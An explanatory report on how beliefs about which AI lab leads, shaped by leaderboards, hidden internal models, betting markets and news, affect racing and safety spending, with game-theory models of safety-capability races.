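# How Beliefs About Which AI Lab Leads Affect Racing, Funding and Safety

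## What it means to lead, and how belief can differ from fact

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few, and they watch each other closely, as do their investors, their customers and the governments that may regulate them. All of these people act on what they believe about which lab is ahead, and they can be wrong. A lab may have a much better model than outsiders suspect, or it may look like the leader after a good launch while a rival has a stronger model it hasn't released. A lab that expects a rival to overtake it may launch early, cut its testing short or refuse to slow down, whether or not the rival is close.

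In December 2026 the two leading labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google, with its Gemini models, is close behind, and Meta also trains frontier models. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run the models. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the top of the field "a two-horse race", but which of the two labs leads depends on what one means by leading.

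### Three ways to be ahead

The easiest lead to observe is the best released model, since anyone can buy access and test it. In mid-November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), based on a composite of tests in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable's score as 65, about three points above Astra's, and its cost as $26.54 per task, more than any of the other 72 models in the cost ranking.

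Other testers disagreed within days. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. On a third index, from the research group Epoch AI, Parekh found the two labs' best public models tied at about 174. So in November, one test ranked Anthropic first, another ranked OpenAI first, and a third had them tied. The results can differ without anyone having made an error, because the tests weigh different kinds of work. Users apply yet another standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems, but that most of the feedback on it was negative because it is so poor at working out what the user wanted.

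A company can also lead commercially, in revenue, users or valuation. Parekh put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and roughly $70 billion for OpenAI, with each company valued at about $1.2 trillion. The company with the best model may not lead commercially, because price, reliability, sales staff and an early start also matter.

People switch between these meanings without noticing. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported the company's claim to have passed Anthropic's most advanced models. Two weeks later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". Both could be right, because OpenAI was referring to test scores, while Karpf, a critic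 of the industry, was referring to Anthropic's coming stock-market listing and two consecutive profitable quarters. The lead in released models also changes quickly. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 highest, at 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra at 57, but within three weeks three newer models had passed them both.

A lab can also lead by having the best unreleased model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies hold models "far more powerful" than anything they have released. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical solutions.

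OpenAI has published one number relevant to whether it is ahead of Anthropic, its models' log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text (lower is better). By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and the best internal model about 0.73, so OpenAI's internal work is ahead of its products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear somewhere around 0.68 to 0.70. But these scores can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, because each lab measures perplexity on its own data and there is no comparable Anthropic figure. The score also misses whatever a model gains by reasoning before it answers.

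In this report, a lab's actual lead is how far its best model, released or not, is ahead of its rivals' best models. Its perceived lead is how far ahead a particular audience believes it to be, so a lab can have several perceived leads at once.

### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best unreleased model and its best released one. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model is useful to its makers before it is ready to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from OpenAI's safety documentation that the company's staff used the GPT-6.2 models internally under a separate set of controls. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists what a trained model needs before public release: filters for dangerous requests, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal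 work, publicity, and extra training in things like slide design that the lab's own researchers don't need. This work takes effort away from building the next model, so Patel expects a leading lab to do less and less of it as the reward for being first to reach much stronger AI outgrows the income from today's products.

The amount of capability a lab can hide is roughly its pace of progress multiplied by the delay before release. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include this relationship in a mathematical model of two competing firms. Each firm picks a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. If a firm's rival sees that capability only after a three-month delay, the firm can have up to three months of top-speed work that its rival doesn't know about. Patel said the pace is rising, so the same delay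 hides more capability than it used to.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would keep models capable of AI research internal. Half expected them to, while 20% expected public release. Those interviewed also saw pressures toward disclosure: the need to earn money, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting. Selling a model lets outsiders measure what it can do, whereas leaks and boasts give them only claims they can't test. One participant described a middle course, in which a lab never releases its large model but sells cheaper ones trained on the large model's outputs.

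Outside observers can misjudge which lab leads because they see only released models. Suppose Lab A has released a model that scores 62 and has an unreleased one that would score 70, while Lab B has released a 65 and has an unreleased 68. The public sees B ahead by three points, but A's best model is ahead by two. The labs are hardly better placed than the public, since each knows its own unreleased model but has to guess at the other's. If A compares its 70 with B's released 65, it will think it is five points ahead. If B compares its 68 with A's released 62, it will think it is six ahead. If each instead assumes that the other's unreleased model is far better than its released one, both will believe they are behind.

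METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to being a neutral party that can look inside the labs and report on which one leads. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave its evaluators access to their most capable internal models. Almost nobody else has had such access, but METR's purpose was to assess risk, and it made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". This is not surprising, since METR depends on the companies' goodwill.

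METR examined one company in more depth for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible, but it is also permanent, because the details that would let an outsider judge a company's lead would often help a rival close it.

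Even accurate disclosure can leave a wrong impression. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure.

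Outsiders can inspect released models, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even in these models, the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The hidden part of a lab's lead also affects later releases, because when a lab uses its best systems to speed up its own research, decisions that no outsider can examine determine which public models will exist later, and when (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026).

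### Who holds these beliefs, and what they can do

Rivals can act fastest. A lab that thinks it is behind can launch earlier, shift computing power to a new model or shorten testing, while one that feels safely ahead can take longer. Judging by its headline alone, The Information's *OpenAI Developing 'Garlic' Model to Counter Google's Recent Gains* describes the first kind of response. This report calls that response pursuit, meaning that a rival speeds up after inferring that another lab has advanced.

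Investors decide which companies can afford the next round of chips and data centres. Customers can switch suppliers, often quickly, and staff take their beliefs with them when they change jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He thinks this works better for the company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

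Governments can fund AI, regulate it, restrict exports or not intervene, and they tend to think about countries as much as companies. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded in August 2026 that which country leads depends on the measure, with capability and capital favouring the United States and cost and industrial capacity favouring China. Officials who look only at the first pair of measures will judge the room for regulation differently from those who look only at the second.

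### Racing, safety spending, pausing and pacing

Racing means developing or releasing models faster than a lab would choose to if no rival could overtake it. For example, a lab is racing if it wants to test a model until May but releases it in March because it expects a rival to release one in April. Fudenberg and Koh use the word more loosely, to describe any firm working at top speed. The narrower sense is more useful here, since a lab may work at top speed simply because its customers want the product.

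Safety spending includes the money, staff, computing power and calendar time that a lab devotes to testing, safeguards and alignment research (work on making models do what people intend). The lab in the example above cut its safety spending by two months of calendar time, even if its safety budget stayed the same.

A pause is a deliberate stop to some training, research or release for a stated period, as when a lab puts off a training run for six weeks to improve its security. Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For example, under one of Amodei's later proposals, as Patel describes it, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to help build a stronger one, while research continued with older tools.

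### Telling the effect of belief from the effect of the lead

A lab that seems to be catching up usually is, so the Garlic report is weak evidence about the effect of belief. If Google's models had improved, OpenAI had good reason to respond, and it would have had the same reason if everyone had known exactly how capable each lab was. Belief has its own effect only if behaviour changes when belief changes and capability does not, or when the two diverge.

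Some episodes come close to meeting this test. A rumour that a rival will launch next week changes what people believe without changing any model. A false rumour is better evidence, because there is no real advance for anyone to respond to. Errors and revisions in rankings can have a similar effect. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, with different tests, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. New tests can shift a ranking like that even if no lab has trained anything new. If investors or rivals then behave differently, the ranking is a plausible cause.

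Surprise launches are more common and harder to interpret. The lab's capability rose when it trained the model, perhaps months before, but outsiders' beliefs jumped on launch day. Customers can also start to leave rivals that day, so a rival that hurries only after the launch may be responding to the news about who leads, or it may be protecting its revenue without caring who has the best model. A result from an unreleased model, such as the Riemann proof, makes these motives easier to separate, because rivals learn something about the lab's strength while their customers have nothing new to buy.

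The launch may also have been planned already. Labs take months to train and prepare a large model, so one released a week after a competitor's cannot have begun as a response to it. At most, the lab changed the date or dropped some of the testing. Showing even that requires knowing the earlier plan, from dated documents or from people who saw the schedule. Executives' own explanations need some care, because blaming rivals can excuse a rushed launch.

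## How rankings, news coverage, polls and betting markets decide who seems ahead

Most outsiders learn which AI lab leads from a ranking of released models, or from news coverage based on one. These rankings leave out unreleased models and also contain errors.

### Votes on LMArena

The best-known ranking by votes is LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation" and thought people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

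Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, LMArena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It finds the set of ratings that best accounts for all the votes at once, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

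P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Suppose A has 1,420 points and B has 1,400. The exponent is −20/400, or −0.05, and 10 to that power is about 0.89, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.89), or about 53%, of the votes. It takes almost 1,200 direct votes between the two models to tell that win rate from an even split with 95% confidence. A 100-point lead raises the expected win rate to 64%.

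The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, that models never compared directly have opponents in common, and that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Even when all this is true, the score measures which answers visitors prefer. They may prefer a long, friendly, neatly formatted answer to a correct one, especially on questions they can't check.

### Private testing and the dispute over its effect

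Singh and colleagues examined 2 million LMArena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers have entered models on LMArena for Cohere, a smaller AI company, and they disclosed this interest in the outcome. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model, then published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs.

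Entering many versions of a model and keeping the best one raises scores even if the versions are identical, because any score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a developer that can keep the best of many copies still benefits from the noise.

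The size of the gain is harder to estimate. The researchers' simulations produced large but inconsistent figures, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. A 20-point margin of error implies a standard error of about 10 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will be rated about 20 points too high on average. By the formula above, a gain of 11 to 20 points means only two or three extra votes in every hundred, but it can still move a model several places where scores are close together.

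LMArena also argued that the boost fades to zero as new users vote. It should, but a new model gets much of its publicity in the first few days, before the boost has faded. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until another 2,000 votes came in after release. That label would warn anyone who looked at the leaderboard itself.

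More votes can't remove the advantage when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena thinks it is good for its users to help developers find their best model. The researchers worry that developers will instead find the model that best suits LMArena's users, which may not be their best. To test the effect of LMArena data, the researchers trained models on varying amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that anyone could gain as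 much on the live leaderboard. But the experiment shows that a model can get much better at the kind of request LMArena's visitors make without getting much better in general.

The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for less than a third. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that its published policy had let any developer test privately since March 2024, if there was capacity. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were fair, but both accept that the largest companies used them most.

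The practice may also explain some rapid changes in first place. A Google model took the top spot on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model regained it the next day. Developing a frontier model takes longer than a week, and Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several versions at once. Someone following the headlines would have seen the lead change twice in a week, although the labs' actual positions had probably hardly changed.

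### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. According to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*, it entered LMArena in second place with a score of 1,417, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta advertised the result. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the ranked model was an "experimental" version optimised for conversation, which was different from the one Meta had released.

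LMArena said on April 8 that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its policies and added the released version to the ranking. That version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. It was in 32nd place, according to a user's April 11 post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The released model ranked 15th of 101 at launch on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests (Epoch AI, *Llama 4 Maverick*).

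Meta's apparent position fell by 30 places in less than a week, although the model people could download hadn't changed. This case comes close to separating belief from capability. But people also learned from the correction that Meta had presented its results misleadingly, and an investor or engineer who thought less of Meta afterwards might have been reacting to that.

### Composite indexes

A composite index replaces voters with a fixed set of tests and averages the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the weights in the current version of the best-known one, which uses nine tests in four equal categories:

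| Category | Tests and their share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | Multi-week office projects (15%), workflows across business software (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | Changes to open-source software (15%), command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Command-line science tasks (15%), research-level physics problems (10%) |
| General (25%) | Factual recall (10%), not guessing when ignorant (5%), hard academic questions (10%) |

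Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice can decide who comes first. Say model X scores 70 on knowledge work and 60 on the other three categories, while model Y scores 66 on coding and science and 58 on the other two. With equal weights, X wins by 62.5 to 62. If coding counts for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, Y wins by 62.8 to 62. Neither set of weights is wrong, since a software company would prefer the second and a consultancy might prefer the first.

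Small gaps can also come from a few tasks or from how often a model guesses. The command-line coding test has 66 tasks and makes up a tenth of the score, so solving seven more tasks adds about one point to the index. A model that guesses on 20% of the questions it can't answer, rather than 60%, gains two points without answering any more questions correctly.

AI models do part of the grading. For the office projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and draws one of them to judge each comparison. The firm mixes the judges to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. It describes its index as more useful than any other single measure for comparing models, but says the index has limitations and may not suit every use. The tests are mostly in English and mostly text.

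The index keeps changing because models would otherwise outgrow the tests. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, dropped one and gave more weight to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that do the grading, which raised scores slightly, and an entirely new version followed in October. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in late October, so a reader comparing the two could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's newer model was worse.

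The top model on the index changed at least twice that autumn. Claude Opus 5 was first on August 6, Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November. The lead over the nearest OpenAI model was one point in October and about three in November. Anthropic made all three models, so the same company led on each of those dates, although another could have led briefly in between. A different choice of tests can reverse leads this small, as the GDPx benchmark did in November.

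Epoch AI's index sets its weights with a statistical model rather than by hand. It estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, much as an exam board does when pupils have sat different papers. This lets it compare models that have taken different tests, including old ones. The index still depends on which tests exist and on how honestly the labs have avoided training for them. It showed Anthropic and OpenAI tied in late November, which is another reason not to make much of a three-point lead in a different ranking.

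### Betting markets

Betting markets on the "best AI model" sell shares that pay one dollar if a named company comes first on a certain date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents means that traders put the company's chance at roughly 30%. Because of how the bets settle, these prices are not a separate source of evidence, even though traders risk money on them.

Under the August 2025 rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was whichever company owned the model with the highest LMArena score at noon, New York time, on August 31. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first in the alphabet won. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* describes a market with the same leaderboard and final tie-break, and gives the example that Google would beat xAI in a tie.

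Under these rules, traders are forecasting LMArena's ranking, so their prices carry over its errors. If a developer had reached first place with a version it never released, and LMArena hadn't corrected the table by the deadline, bets on that developer would have paid out. A trader who was sure that a lab had a much better unreleased model would have had no reason to bet on that lab unless the model would be public and ranked by then. When a journalist writes that a company leads both LMArena and the betting markets, both leads are mostly based on the same votes.

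A betting market's result can depend on details of its rules that few readers check. The August 2025 market used LMArena's scores without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The January 2026 market in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, which attracted $1.1 million in trading and settled for Google, used scores with the adjustment. Because of this difference, two markets on the same question and date could pay out on different companies.

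The prices contain some information that the leaderboard lacks, because traders have to guess what labs will release before the deadline and how much users will like it. They are a reasonable guide to what traders expect labs to launch. A market on which lab is actually ahead can't be settled reliably, because there is no trustworthy public measure of unreleased models.

### News coverage and polls

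Reporters tend to write about who leads on the day a lab releases something, because a launch is a news event with a date. On August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, Goldman (2025) asked in Fortune's *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* whether the model could help the company "reclaim the mantle of undisputed AI leader", and for how long. She added that a lead in this industry never lasts long. Some traders in the August betting market had bought OpenAI shares for 16 to 52 cents, but Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that the market settled in Google's favor. LMArena's voters preferred a Google model to GPT-5 within weeks of a launch that many had expected to put OpenAI back on top. For the reasons above, that doesn't prove Google had the better model, but it does show that a launch-day story is weak evidence of who leads.

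Journalists also have to combine measures that aren't comparable. In his November comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, Parekh drew a pair of scales that balanced on test scores but tipped slightly towards Anthropic because of its revenue and its larger commitments to buy computing power ($895 billion against $750 billion). He set out each measure separately, but a headline doesn't have room for that. Computing commitments concern models that don't exist yet, and a reader who remembers only that Anthropic is slightly ahead could easily take it as a judgement about the current models.

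The amount of news coverage is also a poor measure of which lab people think is ahead. A count of articles would have put Meta near the top in the week of the Llama 4 dispute. To learn what coverage leads people to believe, a researcher would have to record which company each article presents as ahead, and in what respect.

Polls directly measure which lab people think is ahead, but they are weak evidence about the models themselves, since most respondents haven't compared them and many will name the brand they use. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the wording of the question can shift the result by more than that. "Which company has the best AI?", "Which company is winning the AI race?" and "Which AI company do you trust most?" can get different answers from the same person. A poll of buyers that counts each company once also gives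 a small firm as much weight as a bank that spends a thousand times more. No survey of the public can show what OpenAI's managers believe about Anthropic.

### How large is the internal-public gap?

Measuring the internal-public gap requires either access to unreleased models or disclosure by the labs, and in 2026 there was a little of both.

METR tested two of Anthropic's Mythos models before release. In June it ran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved (METR, 2026). This shows a gap between Mythos 5 and those public models, but METR couldn't say how large it was without more hard tasks to find the model's limits. METR's best interpretation was that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend. The model also made poor choices in open-ended research, such as which measure of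 success to focus on.

In the second evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published its observations on November 9, but they dated from September 23, so Anthropic had at least an early version of the model for 47 days before the public could read METR's verdict. The gap was probably longer, since Anthropic must have trained the model before METR could test it.

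The amount of hidden progress in 47 days depends on how fast the lab is moving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. At that rate, 47 days of hidden progress equal about 94 days at the old pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so the 47 days could equal anywhere from 52 to 136 days at the old pace. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the hidden progress on messier work could be smaller.

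The only evidence for OpenAI is the company's own series of log-perplexity scores. Parekh reads the scores as improving from about 0.78 with GPT-6 Astra to 0.76 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later. At that rate, the best internal model, at 0.73, would be about 15 weeks ahead of the public one. This is a rough guess, because the scores are so close together that rounding alone could halve the figure or more than double it, and release dates are a poor guide to when OpenAI trained the models. Still, the gap between OpenAI's public and internal models appears larger than that between its last two flagship releases.

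Anthropic's 47 days is a minimum calculated from two dates, while OpenAI's 15 weeks is an estimate from a test score, so the figures don't show that OpenAI is hiding more than Anthropic. Other numbers that labs publish about themselves are also hard to compare. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of the apparent jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, warned that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index scores higher than the ones Epoch AI measures independently.

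Even full access doesn't produce a clear answer. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. If a lab's staff can't be sure how fast their own company is moving, their estimates of a rival's unreleased work must be much worse.

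## What game theory predicts when labs are unsure who is ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI each have to decide how much testing to do without knowing how good the other's unreleased model is. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes some predictions about such choices. Much of the work on AI races builds on a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The model leaves out almost everything about real labs, but it is simple enough to show exactly where a belief about who is ahead affects a lab's decision.

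### A race in which safety costs speed

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and then extends a model in which several labs race to be the first to build an AI that changes most of society permanently. Each lab has a capability between zero and some maximum, which represents how fast it could go with no precautions. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a lab's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every lab with nothing. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

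The model also includes a measure of how much labs mind losing, called enmity. A lab values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity. A lab with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two labs, each of which knows both capabilities, and call the difference between the capabilities the lead. If the leader picks safety level s, the laggard can still win by picking anything below s − lead. Winning that way is worth almost s − lead to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − enmity) × s. So the laggard accepts defeat as long as:

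(1 − enmity) × s ≥ s − lead, or equivalently s ≤ lead / enmity

The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it picks the highest safety level at which the laggard still accepts defeat:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and lead / enmity

Bova and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.3, the same lead would be enough for full safety. Anything that makes losing less painful therefore increases safety, as a longer lead would.

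More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the top two labs are then usually closer in capability. With an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bova and colleagues' formula for the average risk gives a 48% chance of disaster for two labs and 72% for five.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and his co-authors compared three situations: no lab knows any lab's capability, even its own; each lab knows only its own; and every lab knows every lab's capability. Surprisingly, they found that more knowledge can increase the danger.

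Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that generalises the model, give formulas for all three situations. For two labs with an enmity of 0.6, these work out to the following chances of disaster:

| Highest possible capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows only its own | Both labs know both |
|---|---|---|---|
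| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. A lab that knows nothing about its position only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, whereas a lab that knows its rival is just behind or just ahead knows that a small cut could decide the race. Learning of a bigger lead also improves safety only up to a point. With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.6 is already enough for full safety, so learning that the lead is really 0.9 adds nothing. Leads of 0.1 and 0.9 give an average safety of 0.58, while a lead of 0.5, their midpoint, gives 0.83.

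The comparison between the other two columns can go either way. When labs know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak labs, which assume they are probably behind, cut safety, and sometimes win because their rival is even weaker. Close races are the danger when both capabilities are known. As the range of possible capabilities widens, wins by weak labs become rare faster than close races do, so public knowledge is worse in the second row but not in the first.

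The middle column mostly describes AI labs' situation, since each lab knows only its own unreleased model. Full disclosure could raise or lower the risk, even in this very simple game-theoretic model.

### What a wrong belief about the lead does

All three situations assume that labs are right about what they think they know. But a lab can only use the lead it believes it has in the formula, and the earlier sections gave several reasons that belief could be wrong. The numbers below are this report's own illustration, again with two labs and an enmity of 0.6. Each lab does what would be best if its belief were true and its rival shared it, except where the table says the rival knows the truth.

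| True lead | What the labs believe | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both know the truth | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.3 | Leader thinks its lead is 0.1 | Leader | 0.17 | 83% |
| 0.1 | Both know the truth | Leader | 0.17 | 83% |
| 0.1 | Leader thinks its lead is 0.3, rival knows the truth | Rival | just under 0.40 | just over 60% |
| 0.1 | Both think the lead is 0.3 | Rival | 0.20 | 80% |
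| 0.1 | Each thinks it is 0.3 ahead | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | Each thinks it is 0.1 behind | Leader | 0.07 | 93% |

A leader that underestimates its lead makes the world much more dangerous for no gain, because it would have won anyway. A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race. If it believes it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and an informed rival only 0.1 behind can win with any safety level below 0.4. The rival does so because it would get almost 0.4 from winning, compared with 0.2 from losing. The world is still safer than if the leader had known the truth, because the rival needs to cut safety only enough to beat an unusually careful competitor.

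Too little confidence raises the risk of disaster without changing who wins, while too much confidence lowers the risk but changes who wins. Underconfidence also hurts the leader more in this example, reducing its payoff from 0.5 to 0.17. Overconfidence reduces it only from 0.167 to 0.16, because a leader with an enmity of 0.6 still benefits somewhat from a rival's safe victory. Overconfidence does more harm to the leader as enmity rises. At an enmity of 0.9, the same overestimate reduces the leader's payoff from 0.11 to 0.02.

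The benefit of the leader's overconfidence depends on the rival knowing exactly how little safety it needs to cut. If both labs think the lead is 0.3, the rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, expecting to lose, but wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

The last two rows matter most for real labs, because each lab forms its own estimate from its own evidence. If both labs overlook what the other may be hiding, both think they are ahead and are fairly careful. If both assume the other is hiding something much better, the result is much less safe and is the worst in the table. In this model, neither belief depends on how far apart the labs really are.

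### Races that a small lead does not settle

In Armstrong's model the lab with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery and colleagues thought this was extreme, since progress also depends on luck and on which research bets pay off. In their version the higher score only makes winning more likely:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With an advantage of 0.1, a lab wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the formula approaches Armstrong's rule. A race is more decisive when everyone knows which ideas will work and the lab with more computing power wins than when nobody knows which ideas will work.

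More decisive races are usually more dangerous because labs gain more by cutting safety. Emery and colleagues also found that decisiveness determines whether disclosure helps. Revealing the labs' capabilities makes them compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. In their simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, the calming effect was stronger. Labs that knew only their own capability never found out that one of them had effectively no chance of winning, so they kept taking risks.

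The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), presents the game as a race between states for a dangerous military technology. Disclosure lowers the risk on average across all possible leads, but this is only partly reassuring for AI labs. If the two leading labs' unreleased models are as close as their public ones, both labs would learn from disclosure that they are in the most dangerous kind of race.

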